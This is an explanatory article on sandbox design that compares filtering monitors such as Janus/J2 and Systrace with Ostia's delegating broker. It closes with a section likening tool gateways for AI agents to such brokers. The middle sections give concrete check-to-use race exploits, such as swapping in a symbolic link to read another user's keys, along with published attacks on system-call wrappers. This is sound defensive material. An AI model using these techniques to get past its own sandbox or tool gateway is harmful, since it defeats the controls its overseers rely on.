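# Filtering and delegating sandboxes, from Ostia to AI agent tool gateways

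## What is the difference between filtering a program's calls and carrying them out for it?

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program that its user does not fully trust. It gives that program fewer rights than the user has. The program may be malicious, or it may be legitimate but have a fault that lets a hostile file or web page take control of it. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes how the early web browser Netscape launched a viewer named Ghostscript to show documents in the PostScript format. A PostScript document could make the viewer read and write other files or start further programs, so an attacker only had to get someone to open one. Unix and related systems such as Linux protect each user's files from other users, but this did not prevent the attack, because the viewer ran with all the rights of the person who opened the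 document.

A filtering sandbox inspects each sensitive operation that a program attempts and either lets the program carry it out or blocks it. Under a delegating sandbox, the program cannot perform sensitive operations itself, so a trusted process performs the permitted ones for it. The terms come from *Ostia*, in which Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004) compared J2, their filtering sandbox, with Ostia, their delegating one.

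### Processes, system calls and descriptors

A process is a running program together with its memory. MIT's textbook on a small teaching system describes the kernel as the program at the centre of an operating system that provides services to all the others. A process can work freely within its own memory, but it needs the kernel to open a file, contact another computer or stop another process. A request for one of these services is called a system call.

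Sandbox designers often place their controls at the boundary where a program makes its calls, because every effect on the outside world has to pass through it. The MIT lecture notes add two practical reasons: the boundary already exists for security purposes, and nobody has to rewrite the untrusted program.

Unix programs refer to a file by path name or by descriptor. A path name, such as `/work/report.txt`, is text that the kernel looks up, and the file it leads to depends on the state of the file system at that moment. A descriptor is a small number that the kernel returns after opening the file, and the process uses it for later reading and writing. According to *open(2)*, the Linux manual page for the system call that opens files, a descriptor continues to refer to the same open file even if someone later deletes the path name or points it at a different file.

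A descriptor also works as a permission. The number is an index into a table the kernel keeps for each process, so a process cannot access a file by making up a number. Teaching material from the University of San Francisco (2026) describes it as an "unforgeable capability", where a capability is a token that both identifies a thing and entitles its holder to use it. Delegation relies on one process being able to pass a descriptor to another over a local connection called a Unix domain socket. The receiver can then use the open file even if it never had the right to open it.

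A sandbox need not check every system call. Ostia and J2 both control the calls by which a process obtains a descriptor, such as `open` for files and `socket` for network connections. Neither intervenes when a process reads or writes through a descriptor it already has, which avoids many checks. A sandboxed program starts with almost no descriptors, but processes can pass descriptors to each other, so both sandboxes also control the calls that do this.

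The sandbox policy lists what the program may do. In Garfinkel and colleagues' format, the line `path-allow read /work/*` permits reading any file whose full path begins with `/work/`, and `net-allow outgoing tcp 128.36.31.50 80` permits connections to port 80 on one machine. A component called the policy engine compares each request with these rules. Ostia and J2 use the same policy format, so they can express the same rules, but they enforce them differently.

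Any such system depends on certain parts working correctly, and these parts make up its trusted computing base. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. For a sandbox, it includes the kernel and the trusted process that applies the policy. It excludes the sandboxed program, because the sandbox is meant to be safe even when that program is hostile.

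### Three questions that separate the designs

In both designs, the untrusted program is the client. In a filtering architecture, the trusted process is a monitor, which only allows or denies the client's requests. In a delegating architecture, it is a broker, which checks a request and then performs it for the client.

| | Filtering architecture | Delegating architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the request? | The monitor | The broker |
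| Who performs the operation? | The client | The broker |
| Whose authority does the operation use? | The client's | The broker's |

The kernel opens the file in either case, so "performs" here means making the system call that the kernel acts on. "Authority" means what the kernel would let a process do if that process made the call itself.

The designs differ on the second and third questions but not the first, because both have a trusted process that applies the policy. A client in a filtering sandbox retains the ability to open files, and the monitor decides when it may use that ability. If the monitor approved everything, the client could do whatever its user can do. A client in Ostia cannot open files itself. Garfinkel and colleagues stress that sandboxed processes in Ostia never run with any privilege, and that the trusted processes acting for them hold all of it.

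### One file, opened twice

Suppose a document viewer runs in a sandbox whose policy contains the line `path-allow read /work/*`, and the viewer calls `open("/work/report.txt")` to read the file. A filtering sandbox such as J2 handles the call as follows.

1. The viewer, which is the client, makes the system call. The kernel recognises `open` as a sensitive call, suspends the client and sends the details of the call to the monitor.
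2. The monitor compares `/work/report.txt` with the policy, finds the matching rule and answers "allow".
3. The kernel wakes the client, and the client's own call continues from where it stopped. The kernel now looks up the path name, applies its ordinary permission checks to the client and opens the file.
4. The client receives a descriptor and reads the file through it, without further involvement from the monitor.

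If the policy had forbidden the file, the monitor would have returned "deny" and the kernel would have made the call fail with an error code.

Before the viewer starts in a delegating sandbox such as Ostia, the kernel is already set to refuse any attempt by the client to open a file directly. The same line of the viewer's code then leads to a different sequence of steps.

1. The viewer attempts the same call. Software that the sandbox has placed in the viewer's memory turns the call into a message to the broker, which amounts to "open `/work/report.txt` for reading".
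2. The broker compares the path name with the policy and finds the matching rule.
3. The broker makes its own `open` call. The kernel looks up the path name on the broker's behalf, applies its ordinary permission checks to the broker and gives the broker a descriptor.
4. The broker passes the descriptor to the client over their shared connection, and the client reads the file through it directly.

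If the policy forbids the file, the broker returns an error and makes no call.

The two designs look much the same from the viewer's side. In both, it requests a file by name, receives a number, and then reads the file itself. In the filtering design, the monitor examines the path name and the kernel later looks it up again for the viewer, so the file behind the name can change in between. In the delegating design, the process that decides whether to allow the call also makes it, so it can choose how to make it.

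For some operations, such as renaming a file or creating a directory, Ostia's broker carries out the whole request and reports only whether it succeeded. The client receives no descriptor, so it gains no lasting permission.

### Cases near the boundary

Real systems can blur this distinction, but asking who performs each call, and with whose authority, helps to classify them. Some filtering sandboxes can change a call's arguments before it continues, or raise the client's privileges for the duration of one call. These sandboxes are still filters because the client makes the call.

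Using a more sophisticated checker doesn't change whether a system is a filter, either. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to judge the system calls of AI coding tools, but it is still a filter because the calls it approves proceed as usual.

One Linux mechanism is harder to classify. Since version 5.9, a supervising process that is notified of another process's system call to open a file can open the file itself and return the descriptor as the result of that call, as the short demonstration program *seccomp_unotify_openat.c* shows. The supervisor uses its own authority to open the file, just as a broker does. But the sandbox as a whole is not a delegating one if the supervised process can still open the same file through another call that nobody intercepts, because a delegating architecture is supposed to remove that power.

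### From sandboxed programs to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that lets it call tools. The model requests an action, the software returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, shows a call to a tool named `search` with the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Other tools edit files, run shell commands or change records in a company's systems, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising tool calls, treats the call as the place where text becomes action. A gateway is a process that tool calls pass through before they are executed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likens it to the gateways that companies already place in front of their programming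 interfaces. A gateway can examine arguments as well as tool names. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) shows why this matters with a tool that adjusts how many copies of a service are running, which becomes dangerous when the number is zero. Some gateways only decide whether a call may go ahead, while others also make the call.

A language model can only produce text, so other software always has to carry out its requests. That software often runs on the user's machine with access to the user's files and passwords, and it executes whatever the model requests. For the purposes of control, the model and that software together are the client, which has the authority to act unless someone has taken it away. So having other software carry out the model's requests does not by itself make an AI agent a client in a delegating sandbox.

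Some terms have different meanings in work on sandboxing and on AI. Garfinkel and colleagues called Ostia's trusted process an "agent", meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, whereas an AI agent is the untrusted party whose actions need control. Calling the trusted process a "broker" avoids this confusion. "Client" also has a second meaning, since in the Model Context Protocol it refers to the software that sends tool calls to a server, whether or not anyone distrusts it. "Delegation" in a delegating architecture means that the power to act has moved from the client to the broker, but in writing about AI it often means that one AI agent hands part of its task to another, as in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

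Like Ostia's broker, a gateway that runs tool calls itself receives a request from an untrusted party, checks it against a policy and carries it out. Garfinkel and colleagues argued that this arrangement made their sandbox safer than a filter, partly because races between the check and the operation became easier to prevent. A gateway that runs the calls itself may not gain the same safety. Ostia controlled processes on one machine, where the kernel blocked their direct access to files and a descriptor stood for exactly one open file. A gateway may pass a command to a shell, or a request to a database that another company runs, and the AI agent may have another way to reach the same resource.

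## Why is checking a call before it runs not enough?

A monitor checks a call before the kernel runs it, and other programs keep running in between. If one of them changes something the call depends on, the kernel may carry out an operation that the monitor never approved. This flaw is called a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). Garfinkel and colleagues consider such races a fundamental property of filtering.

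A hostile program can use another thread, or another process, to interfere with a call while the monitor checks it, because the kernel suspends only the thread that made the call. Threads are sequences of instructions within a process that run at the same time and share its memory.

### What can change after the check

The threads of a process share memory, a table of descriptors and a current working directory, which is where the kernel starts looking when a path name does not begin with `/`. *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel's 2003 paper on the problems he and his colleagues met while building J2, shows how a program can exploit the shared directory. One thread, working in `/tmp`, calls `open("shadow")`. The monitor resolves this to `/tmp/shadow` and allows it. Before the kernel continues, another thread changes the shared directory to `/etc`, which the policy also permits. The kernel then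 opens `/etc/shadow`, a protected file of password data.

A program gives the kernel a path name by passing the address in memory where the text begins. The monitor reads the text at that address to check it, and the kernel reads it again to carry out the call. Processes normally have separate memory, but two of them can set up a shared region that both can write to. If the path name is in a shared region, another process can replace `/tmp/foo` with `/etc/shadow` between the two reads. Descriptors and other plain numbers are safe from this attack because the kernel copies them as soon as the call begins.

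Every process on the machine shares the file system, so changes to it can affect even a single-threaded program with no shared memory.

### How `report.txt` becomes another file

A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects a lookup to another path. Suppose the document viewer from the earlier example may read and write files under `/work`, and a malicious document has taken control of it. The attacker wants `/home/ana/keys.txt`, which belongs to Ana, the person running the viewer. The kernel's ordinary permissions would let the viewer open that file, but the sandbox policy forbids it. The attacker then starts a helper process in the same sandbox.

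| Step | Event | Where `/work/report.txt` leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The viewer calls `open("/work/report.txt")`, and the kernel suspends it | The report |
| 2 | The monitor looks up the path, finds an ordinary file under `/work` and answers "allow" | The report |
| 3 | The helper deletes the file and puts a symbolic link with the same name in its place | `/home/ana/keys.txt` |
| 4 | The kernel resumes the call, looks up the path again and follows the link | `/home/ana/keys.txt` |
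| 5 | The viewer receives a descriptor for Ana's keys | `/home/ana/keys.txt` |

The viewer can now read the keys for as long as it keeps the descriptor, since the monitor does not check reads.

The monitor can't solve this problem by resolving the path before checking it, which means following any links to find the real file's full name. Resolving catches a link that already exists at step 2. Here there is no link yet, so `/work/report.txt` resolves to itself, and the kernel still has to look that name up at step 4. Resolving the path a second time only shortens the gap between the check and the kernel's lookup. Garfinkel points out that replacing the client's path with the resolved one doesn't help either, because any part of the resolved path, including the directory, can become a link.

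Repeating a check may add little protection, as experiments on a related problem show. Some Unix programs run with the rights of the administrator account, root, and have to check whether the user who started them may open a given file. Dean and Hu proposed repeating the check and the opening several times, so that an attacker would have to win every race. Their recommended setting required 15 wins in a row, and they estimated the chance of success at less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues attacked the scheme at that setting and won 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. They slowed the victim's lookups with directories that the system had to fetch from disk, which gave them time to switch links so that the name led to a different file. Like a sandbox monitor that checks a call before it runs, these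 programs relied on a name leading to the same file twice.

Garfinkel's group also tried restricting links. Forbidding a client to create links to protected files was not enough, because the client could rename an existing link. If the sandbox forbade that too, the client could rename a directory with a suitable link inside it. Linux can also refuse to open a path whose last part is a link, but with this option it still follows links in earlier parts of the path.

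### J2's repairs and their price

J2 is the second version of Janus, an early sandbox that several later filters copied. The original Janus used operating systems' existing general-purpose tracing interfaces, which turned out to be poorly suited to security. J2 instead loads its own module into the kernel, while its monitor remains an ordinary process. The module attaches the monitor to every new process that a client starts, before that process can run.

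J2's main fix is for arguments in shared memory. When a client makes a sensitive call, the module copies any path name or network address into a buffer inside the kernel. The monitor checks this copy and the kernel uses it to carry out the call, so changing the original text has no effect.

The module also resolves each path name when copying it, which prevents another race. Suppose a client is working in `/tmp/foo/bar` and asks for `../../etc/shadow`, where each `..` means "one directory up". The monitor resolves this to `/tmp/etc/shadow` and allows it. If an accomplice then moves `bar` directly into `/tmp`, the same relative path leads to `/etc/shadow`. In J2 the kernel already has the full path `/tmp/etc/shadow`, so moving the directory doesn't change which file the call reaches.

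These repairs put more code into the kernel, where a mistake can expose the whole machine, while a mistake in the monitor would usually defeat only the sandbox. Copying arguments accounts for about 25% of the code in J2's module. It also creates a new danger, because the kernel must accept arguments from its own memory. Garfinkel notes that a client might gain access to kernel memory if the module redirected an address wrongly. He thought the copying was easy to verify, and his group reduced the risk by listing the arguments of each call in a single table.

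J2 refuses to run multithreaded programs because, even with a protected copy of the path name, one thread can change the working directory or descriptors that another is using. Garfinkel and colleagues saw no simple way for a filter to prevent this. J2 also remains open to the attack on `report.txt`, because the kernel looks up the resolved path after the monitor has approved it. Garfinkel and colleagues add that it took many years after the first paper on filtering sandboxes to discover all these races, and that they might still be overlooking others.

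### Wrong records and unsafe refusals

A monitor can make the wrong decision even when nothing changes after the check. Its decision often depends on earlier calls, and its record of them can be wrong. Garfinkel describes a policy that let a web server accept connections on port 80 over TCP but not over UDP, the internet's other main transport protocol. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket, or network endpoint, when the client created it.

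Suppose descriptor 6 is a UDP socket and descriptor 7 is a TCP socket. The client closes 7, then calls `dup2` to make 7 a duplicate of 6. Janus did not track `dup2`, so its record still listed 7 as TCP, and it let the client attach a UDP socket to port 80. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to look up what a descriptor refers to in the kernel instead of keeping a separate record. Even then, in a multithreaded program, another thread could change the descriptor after the lookup.

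Denying a call can also cause harm. Some programs start with root privileges and later drop them by calling `setuid`. If the sandbox blocks that call, the program keeps those privileges. Garfinkel found that many programs, including several common background services on FreeBSD, never check whether `setuid` succeeded, so when it fails they continue running with more privileges than intended. He recommends allowing calls that reduce privileges, or stopping the program if the policy cannot allow them.

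### Systrace's argument replacement

Systrace, a filter similar to J2, came with the OpenBSD and NetBSD operating systems. In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003), Provos acknowledged the races and claimed to have eliminated them. His monitor turned each argument into a standard form, which for a file meant the full path with every link resolved. The kernel then ran the call with this version instead of the client's original. It kept the new arguments in a buffer that the client could read but not change.

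So far this resembles J2, but Provos also made the kernel refuse to follow any link while carrying out the call, since a resolved path should contain none. In the attack on `report.txt`, the kernel would reach the helper's new link at step 4 and the call would fail. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a year later that they knew of no filtering sandbox with a working solution to symbolic link races. They objected that any part of a resolved path can still become a link. This is a valid objection to a sandbox that only resolves paths, but not to one in which the kernel also refuses to follow links.

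Provos also let each policy choose the error code a denied call returns. A program could then receive an error it was written to handle, such as "file not found".

### Watson's attacks

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) tested whether attackers could win these races in practice. Watson uses "wrapper" to mean code that intercepts system calls. He attacked Systrace and two filters that ran entirely inside the kernel, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) and CerbNG, and bypassed protections in all three.

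- In GSWTK, he first attacked a selection of wrappers and then inspected the rest. Of the 23 available for Unix, 16 had at least one vulnerability. Those that looked only at which call a program made, and not at its arguments in memory, were not vulnerable.
- With Systrace, he tested two sets of rules. One came from Sysjail, which confines programs to a restricted environment, and he made a program use a network address that Sysjail had not approved. The other came from a prerelease version of Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, and he made it log the wrong commands.
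- In CerbNG, he also falsified the record of which commands had run. CerbNG tried to protect arguments by making the memory that held them read-only, but he found several faults in that protection.

The results for GSWTK and CerbNG show that moving the monitor into the kernel is not enough. Their wrappers still read the arguments from the client's memory separately from the kernel code that carried out the call. The time between the two reads was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in GSWTK, or a few microseconds on Watson's machine. It was more than 100,000 cycles in Systrace, which had to consult a separate process. Watson's attacks succeeded every time on both GSWTK and Systrace. They also worked on computers with a single processor, where he could make the kernel pause by forcing it to fetch memory from disk.

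The version of Systrace that Watson attacked lacked the protected buffer that Provos had described. It put replaced arguments in a reserved part of the client's own memory, where another thread could overwrite them. On OpenBSD, Watson found that even a program without threads could replace that part with memory it shared with another process. Provos replied in a short post, *Evading System Sandbox Containment*, that the buffer had prevented this problem in his original prototype, though it slowed it slightly, and that he hoped OpenBSD and NetBSD would adopt it. NetBSD removed Systrace instead. *Rationale on removing systrace from NetBSD*, a blog post by hubertf (2008), includes an explanation from NetBSD developer David Laight, who said that a filter must check a copy that no other program can write to and then pass that same copy to the call, even when it has changed nothing.

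A protected copy of a call's arguments prevents what Watson calls "syntactic" races, in which an attacker changes an argument's value after the check. It doesn't prevent "semantic" races, in which an attacker changes how the kernel interprets that value. For example, descriptor 7 may refer to a different socket by the time the kernel acts on it. Systrace's ban on following links addresses one important semantic race, but others need separate fixes.

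Later Linux mechanisms have similar limits. According to *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, seccomp filters avoid these races by never following an address into the client's memory, so they cannot check path names. The notification mechanism described earlier can read path names, but Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* says it is "explicitly not intended" for implementing security policy.

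Watson concluded that a filter is in the wrong place to coordinate with the kernel. He saw more promise in putting the check inside the kernel code that uses the object, where the kernel can lock the object until the operation finishes. Linux Security Modules and a similar framework in FreeBSD put their checks there. He also pointed to designs that send the whole request as a message, including Ostia, whose broker opens the file itself.

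## How does Ostia carry out operations for a sandboxed program?

Ostia grew out of a suggestion in Garfinkel's 2003 paper on the problems of filtering. As one way to avoid races over file names, he proposed barring a program from the file system and having it send its requests to a separate process, which could open files safely on its behalf. Preliminary experiments had been promising. The following year, Garfinkel and colleagues presented Ostia, which applies the same idea to files, network connections, signals and user identities.

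Ostia has three parts. A small kernel module stops sandboxed processes from making certain calls. An "emulation library" inside each process turns those calls into messages, and a broker receives them.

### The kernel module and the emulation library

The kernel module blocks a fixed set of calls that give direct access to sensitive resources, such as `open` and `socket`, whatever their arguments. It does not read the user's policy. If Ostia runs as root, it also uses `chroot` to make an empty directory the top of each client's file system, so a client that got an `open` call past the module would find no files to open.

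Blocking these calls alone would break most programs, because ordinary programs often open files and haven't been rewritten for the sandbox. The module therefore redirects blocked calls to the emulation library, which Ostia places in the program's memory. The library sends the request to the broker, waits for the reply and returns the result to the program as the kernel would.

The library has to be in memory before the program starts. Most programs use shared libraries, which code called the dynamic loader opens before the program runs. An earlier version of Ostia redirected calls by replacing the shared libraries with modified copies. Garfinkel had pointed out that this technique leaves a gap, because the loader must open files before it can load the replacements. Ostia closes the gap with its own loader, and a sandboxed program starts as follows.

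1. The broker reads the policy and starts a child process. The child gives up the resources it inherited, keeping only the standard descriptors for input, output and error messages.
2. The child enters the sandbox, so the module's restrictions now apply to it. It then runs Ostia's loader instead of the program that the user named.
3. The loader, which contains the emulation library, tells the kernel module where to redirect blocked calls. It then copies the program into memory and starts it.

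When the ordinary dynamic loader runs and tries to open shared libraries, its calls already go to the broker.

Operating system researchers had used similar techniques to run Unix programs on Mach, a system with a deliberately small kernel. They converted Unix calls into messages to ordinary processes that provided the services. Those systems had to reproduce the whole Unix interface, whereas Ostia redirects only the calls that matter for access control.

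### Why nobody has to trust the library

The emulation library is in the client's memory, so a hostile client can overwrite or bypass it. Suppose a malicious document has taken control of the viewer from the earlier examples. If the viewer calls `open` directly, the kernel module blocks the call. If it writes its own messages to the broker, the broker checks them against the same policy as usual. The viewer can also send malformed messages, so the broker has to check the format of everything it receives.

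None of this gives the attacker access to a file that the policy forbids. A client that damages its library only loses the code that makes its blocked calls work. The library is therefore outside the trusted computing base, unlike Ostia's kernel module.

Garfinkel and colleagues took advantage of this by moving work from the broker into the library. For example, `truncate` shortens a file identified by its path name. The library replaces it with three simpler calls that open the file, shorten it through its descriptor and close it, so the broker needs no code for `truncate`. The library also gathers a call's arguments from the client's memory and packs them into a message. A mistake in this code could make a program fail but could not give it extra access.

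### Opening `report.txt`

Suppose Ana runs the viewer in Ostia with the policy line `path-allow read /work/*`, and the viewer calls `open("/work/report.txt")` to read the file.

1. The call enters the kernel. Ostia's module finds that `open` is on its list and, instead of letting the call run, passes control to the emulation library inside the viewer.
2. The library puts the path name and the type of access, which is read-only, into a message. It sends this over the Unix domain socket that connects the viewer to its broker, and waits.
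3. The broker receives the message in its own memory, where the viewer cannot alter it. It adopts Ana's user identity and the viewer's current working directory.
4. The broker checks the path name against the policy and finds the rule that permits reading under `/work`. Checking a path can take several system calls, because the broker has to make sure that the file it opens is the one it approved.
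5. The broker opens the file. The kernel applies its ordinary permission checks to the broker, which is acting as Ana, and returns a descriptor, for example number 9.
6. The broker sends the descriptor back over the socket. The kernel adds the same open file to the viewer's own table under a number that is free there, for example 4.
7. The library returns 4 to the viewer as the result of its `open` call. The viewer then calls `read` on descriptor 4, and this call goes straight to the kernel.

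The library also speeds up later calls. If the machine instructions that made the call have the expected form, the library replaces them with a jump to its own code. The next time the viewer reaches that point, it jumps to the library without entering the kernel first. An attacker can't bypass the sandbox by restoring the original instructions, because the module would block the call again.

Ostia controls `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`, the calls that can pass descriptors between processes. A client such as the viewer can use them directly only on the socket that connects it to its own broker. Without this exception, the client would need the broker's help to contact the broker.

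The Linux notification mechanism described earlier can redirect calls without a special module or a library in the client. When the supervising process opens a file, it adds the descriptor to the client's table, which the Linux man-pages describe as equivalent to passing it over a socket. The supervisor has to read the path name from the client's memory, while Ostia's broker receives it in a message. If the client exits before the supervisor reads the path, Linux might give its process ID to a new process, so the supervisor must confirm that the original call is still waiting to avoid reading the wrong process's memory.

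### Which calls go to the broker

Ostia's broker has to handle any call that identifies a file or network address by name. Calls that only use a descriptor the client already has can usually go straight to the kernel.

| How Ostia handles the call | Examples | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| The broker performs it and passes back a descriptor | `open`, `socket` | A descriptor, or an error |
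| The broker performs it and reports the result | `rename`, `mkdir`, `chmod`, `kill` | Success, or an error |
| The client sends a descriptor, and the broker changes the file or socket it refers to | `bind`, `ioctl` | Success, or an error |
| The broker answers from its own records | `chdir`, `getcwd`, `umask`, `setuid`, `getuid` | The recorded value, success, or an error |
| The client makes the call itself | `read`, `write`, `fstat`, `dup2`, `close`, `getpid` | The kernel's own result |
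| Ostia forbids it | `chroot` | An error |

Garfinkel and colleagues do not list the calls that Ostia forbids completely. The `chroot` example comes from Garfinkel's earlier paper, which mentions it as a call that a sandbox might forbid whatever its arguments. *Isolation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on computer security, shows why `chroot` is dangerous. On one version of the Ultrix operating system, a confined program could create a directory containing a false password file, use `chroot` to make that directory the top of the file system, and then use the false passwords to become root.

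The `kill` call sends a signal to a process, often to stop it. Ostia's broker sends signals on the client's behalf, but only to other processes in the same sandbox, so a hijacked viewer cannot shut down Ana's other programs.

Servers use `bind` to attach a socket to the port where they will accept connections. Suppose a sandboxed web server has obtained a socket from its broker and calls `bind` for port 80. The library sends the socket's descriptor and the port number to the broker. The broker can query the kernel about the socket, and it binds the socket if the policy permits this. Both processes have descriptors for the same socket, so the binding also takes effect for the server.

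Ostia's broker examines the socket itself instead of relying on the client's descriptor number, so clients can duplicate and close descriptors without needing the broker's permission. This avoids the `dup2` mistake in the original Janus.

### What the broker has to imitate

According to MIT's lecture notes, a system call doesn't contain all the information that determines its effect. For example, the file a relative path name refers to depends on the working directory.

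When a broker makes a call for a client, the kernel uses the broker's working directory instead of the client's. The broker must therefore reproduce every property of the client that affects the result, or programs will stop working correctly. For file operations, these are mainly the working directory, the file creation mask and the user and group identities.

The working directory is the simplest of these. When the client calls `chdir` to change directory, the library sends the request to the broker, which updates its record of the client's working directory. The broker switches to the recorded directory before it interprets any later path name. When the client calls `getcwd` to get its current directory, the broker answers from the same record.

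The file creation mask, which programs set with `umask`, lists permissions to withhold from new files. A program might use it to stop other users from reading a new password file. If the broker created the file with its own mask instead of the program's, everyone on the machine might be able to read it.

The kernel decides whether to open a file partly based on the caller's identity. An Ostia client runs without any privilege, so it cannot use its own kernel identity to open files. The broker records the identity that the client is supposed to have and adopts it before making a call. The kernel then applies its ordinary permission checks as if that user had made the call, so each request must pass both the sandbox policy and the kernel's checks. If the broker ran as root and skipped this step, a broadly written policy rule could give the client access to files that its user has no right to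 open.

A web server might start as root and then call `setuid` to switch to a less powerful account. Outside a sandbox, the kernel would change the identity of the server's process. In Ostia, the process never has root privileges, so the broker changes its record of the server's identity and performs the server's later operations under the less powerful account. If the server calls `getuid` to check its identity, the broker returns the recorded one. The policy file can also set the user, group and directory that a program starts with.

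This partly solves the problem of programs that ignore a failed `setuid` and continue as root. Garfinkel had recommended giving a program its own copy of sensitive information where possible, instead of blocking changes. Ostia does this for identities, so the program can change its recorded identity in the normal way without changing its real one.

Garfinkel had advised sandbox designers not to duplicate the operating system's records or code, because copies can contain mistakes or become outdated. Ostia's broker duplicates some of both. Its records are less risky than a filter's, because the client's own working directory and identity in the kernel no longer decide which files the client can open. The broker uses the same record to check a request and to carry it out, so the two steps can't rely on conflicting records.

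The code for changing identities is harder to defend on these grounds. Unix has complicated rules about which identity changes a process can make, and other researchers had warned that these rules were easy to get wrong. Garfinkel and colleagues report that the work was not difficult and that they took most of the code directly from the Linux kernel. Copying helps make the code accurate, but somebody still has to update it if the rules in Linux change.

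### Starting another program

A Unix process starts a new program by calling `execve`, which replaces the program in the process's memory but keeps the process itself. No other process can do this on its behalf, because if the broker called `execve`, the new program would replace the broker and leave the client as it was.

The client therefore has to make the call, but `execve` identifies the new program by its path name, and clients are not supposed to use path names directly. Ostia's kernel module solves this by adding a call, `fexecve`, that identifies the program by a descriptor. The broker can open the program file after checking the policy, which has a separate permission for running files. The client then uses the descriptor to replace its own memory with the new program.

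When a client runs a new program, the emulation library is erased from memory. To restore it, the library arranges beforehand for Ostia's loader to start first and load a fresh copy. A hostile client could skip this step, but the kernel module would still restrict the new program, which could not open files until it contacted the broker itself.

### Creating another process

Programs create new processes by calling `fork`, which makes a near-identical copy of the calling process, including its descriptors. Each client process in Ostia has its own broker, so the copy needs one too.

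1. The client calls `fork`, and the emulation library notifies the broker before the copy exists.
2. The broker forks first, creating a second broker with the same records. It sends the client a descriptor for a socket connected to the new broker.
3. The client now performs the real `fork`. Both the original client and its copy have connections to both brokers.
4. The original client closes its connection to the new broker, and the copy closes its connection to the old one.

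On Unix, a new process inherits its parent's working directory, file creation mask and identity, and each process can then change its own without affecting the other. Copying the broker gives the new client a broker with the same records as the parent's, and the two brokers can then update their records independently.

### Why one broker cannot serve every process

J2 uses a single monitor for the whole sandbox, which takes requests from its clients one at a time. This works because the monitor only has to decide whether to allow each call. If an allowed call takes a long time, the client waits in the kernel while the monitor moves on to the next request.

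A broker also has to carry out the call, and some calls do not finish until another process does something. Suppose a sandbox has one broker and two processes, a producer that sends data and a consumer that receives it. The consumer runs first and calls `recvmsg`. The broker makes the call and waits, because no data has arrived. The producer then calls `sendmsg`, but the broker cannot handle the request while it is waiting for that data. Neither process can continue, even though the program has no bug and the policy permits everything it does.

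Ostia avoids this deadlock by giving each client process its own broker. The consumer's broker can wait while the producer's broker sends the data. Garfinkel and colleagues also found this design simpler because each broker keeps records for only one process.

### Threads that share a directory

The threads of one program can share a working directory and a file creation mask, but Ostia gives each thread its own broker. If one thread changes a shared working directory with `chdir`, the brokers for the other threads that share it have to update their records too.

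Ostia's brokers are separate processes, so each has its own working directory. Between requests, each broker checks whether another has recorded a change of directory and, if so, updates its own. If the brokers were threads of a single process, they would share a working directory, but they would interfere with each other because a broker changes its directory while checking path names. Making them take turns would prevent this but slow the program down.

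Each thread also needs to find the connection to its own broker. Threads share a descriptor table, so each connection has a different number. Ostia's kernel module helps each thread store its connection's number.

Garfinkel and colleagues note that when a program uses threads, a filter needs extra code to stop shared information from causing races, while a delegating sandbox needs extra code to share information between brokers. If a filter lacks this code, the program could reach a forbidden file. If Ostia lacks it, a broker that missed a change of directory might open the wrong file, but it would still have checked that file against the policy.

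### Returning something other than what the program requested

The broker decides how to carry out a request, so it can also return something different from what the program asked for, which is useful when a plain refusal would cause trouble. Garfinkel describes a tracing interface on the Solaris operating system under which a blocked call could return only one error, meaning that the call had been interrupted. Some programs kept retrying the call and never got any further.

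If a program needs to read `/etc/shadow` but the user doesn't want it to see the real password data, Ostia's broker could open a substitute file prepared for that program and return that file's descriptor. The program would continue normally, treating the substitute as `/etc/shadow`.

Brokers can make similar changes to network connections. When a program requests a socket, the broker could return one that already runs through a firewall using SOCKS, a protocol for relaying connections through an intermediary. It could also attach a socket filter, a Linux feature that restricts what can pass over a connection. The broker has to set up these restrictions before handing over the socket because it does not see the program's later reads and writes. The program cannot easily remove them because Ostia also controls the calls that change a socket's settings.

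Filters need more kernel code for each new kind of change they make to a call's arguments, result or privileges, because the client's own call still runs in the kernel. An Ostia broker is an ordinary program that can make the same changes by issuing a different call, or several calls, in place of the client's.

Garfinkel warns that any departure from the operating system's normal behaviour can break programs or create new security holes, so he favours giving a program a realistic copy when substituting a resource. For example, a substitute password file in the wrong format could be worse for the program than a clear error.

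A broker can even let a sandboxed program do something it could not do outside the sandbox. Linux man-pages give the example of a program that needs to mount a disk but lacks the privilege because it runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system. A more privileged supervisor can receive the blocked call, mount the disk in the container and report success to the program, which can then use the disk.

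## Was Ostia safer than a filter, and what did it cost?

Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that a delegating sandbox was safer than a filter. They claimed the following security advantages for it:

- The client cannot change the arguments, working directory or descriptors that a sensitive call uses, because the broker holds them.
- The broker decides how to make each call, so it can open files in a way that resists races.
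- Clients run without any privilege, which limits the damage if one of them bypasses the sandbox.
- The sandbox adds very little code to the kernel.
- The untrusted emulation library does some of the complicated work, so the policy engine can be simpler.

They supported these claims by reasoning about the two designs and counting lines of code, and reported no attempt to attack Ostia. In their speed measurements, Ostia was usually slower than J2.

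### Races that disappear

J2 has to protect each thing that a client or its accomplice might change during a call. In Ostia, they can't change most of these things, because the broker reads the path name or network address from a message in its own memory and makes the call with its own descriptors and working directory.

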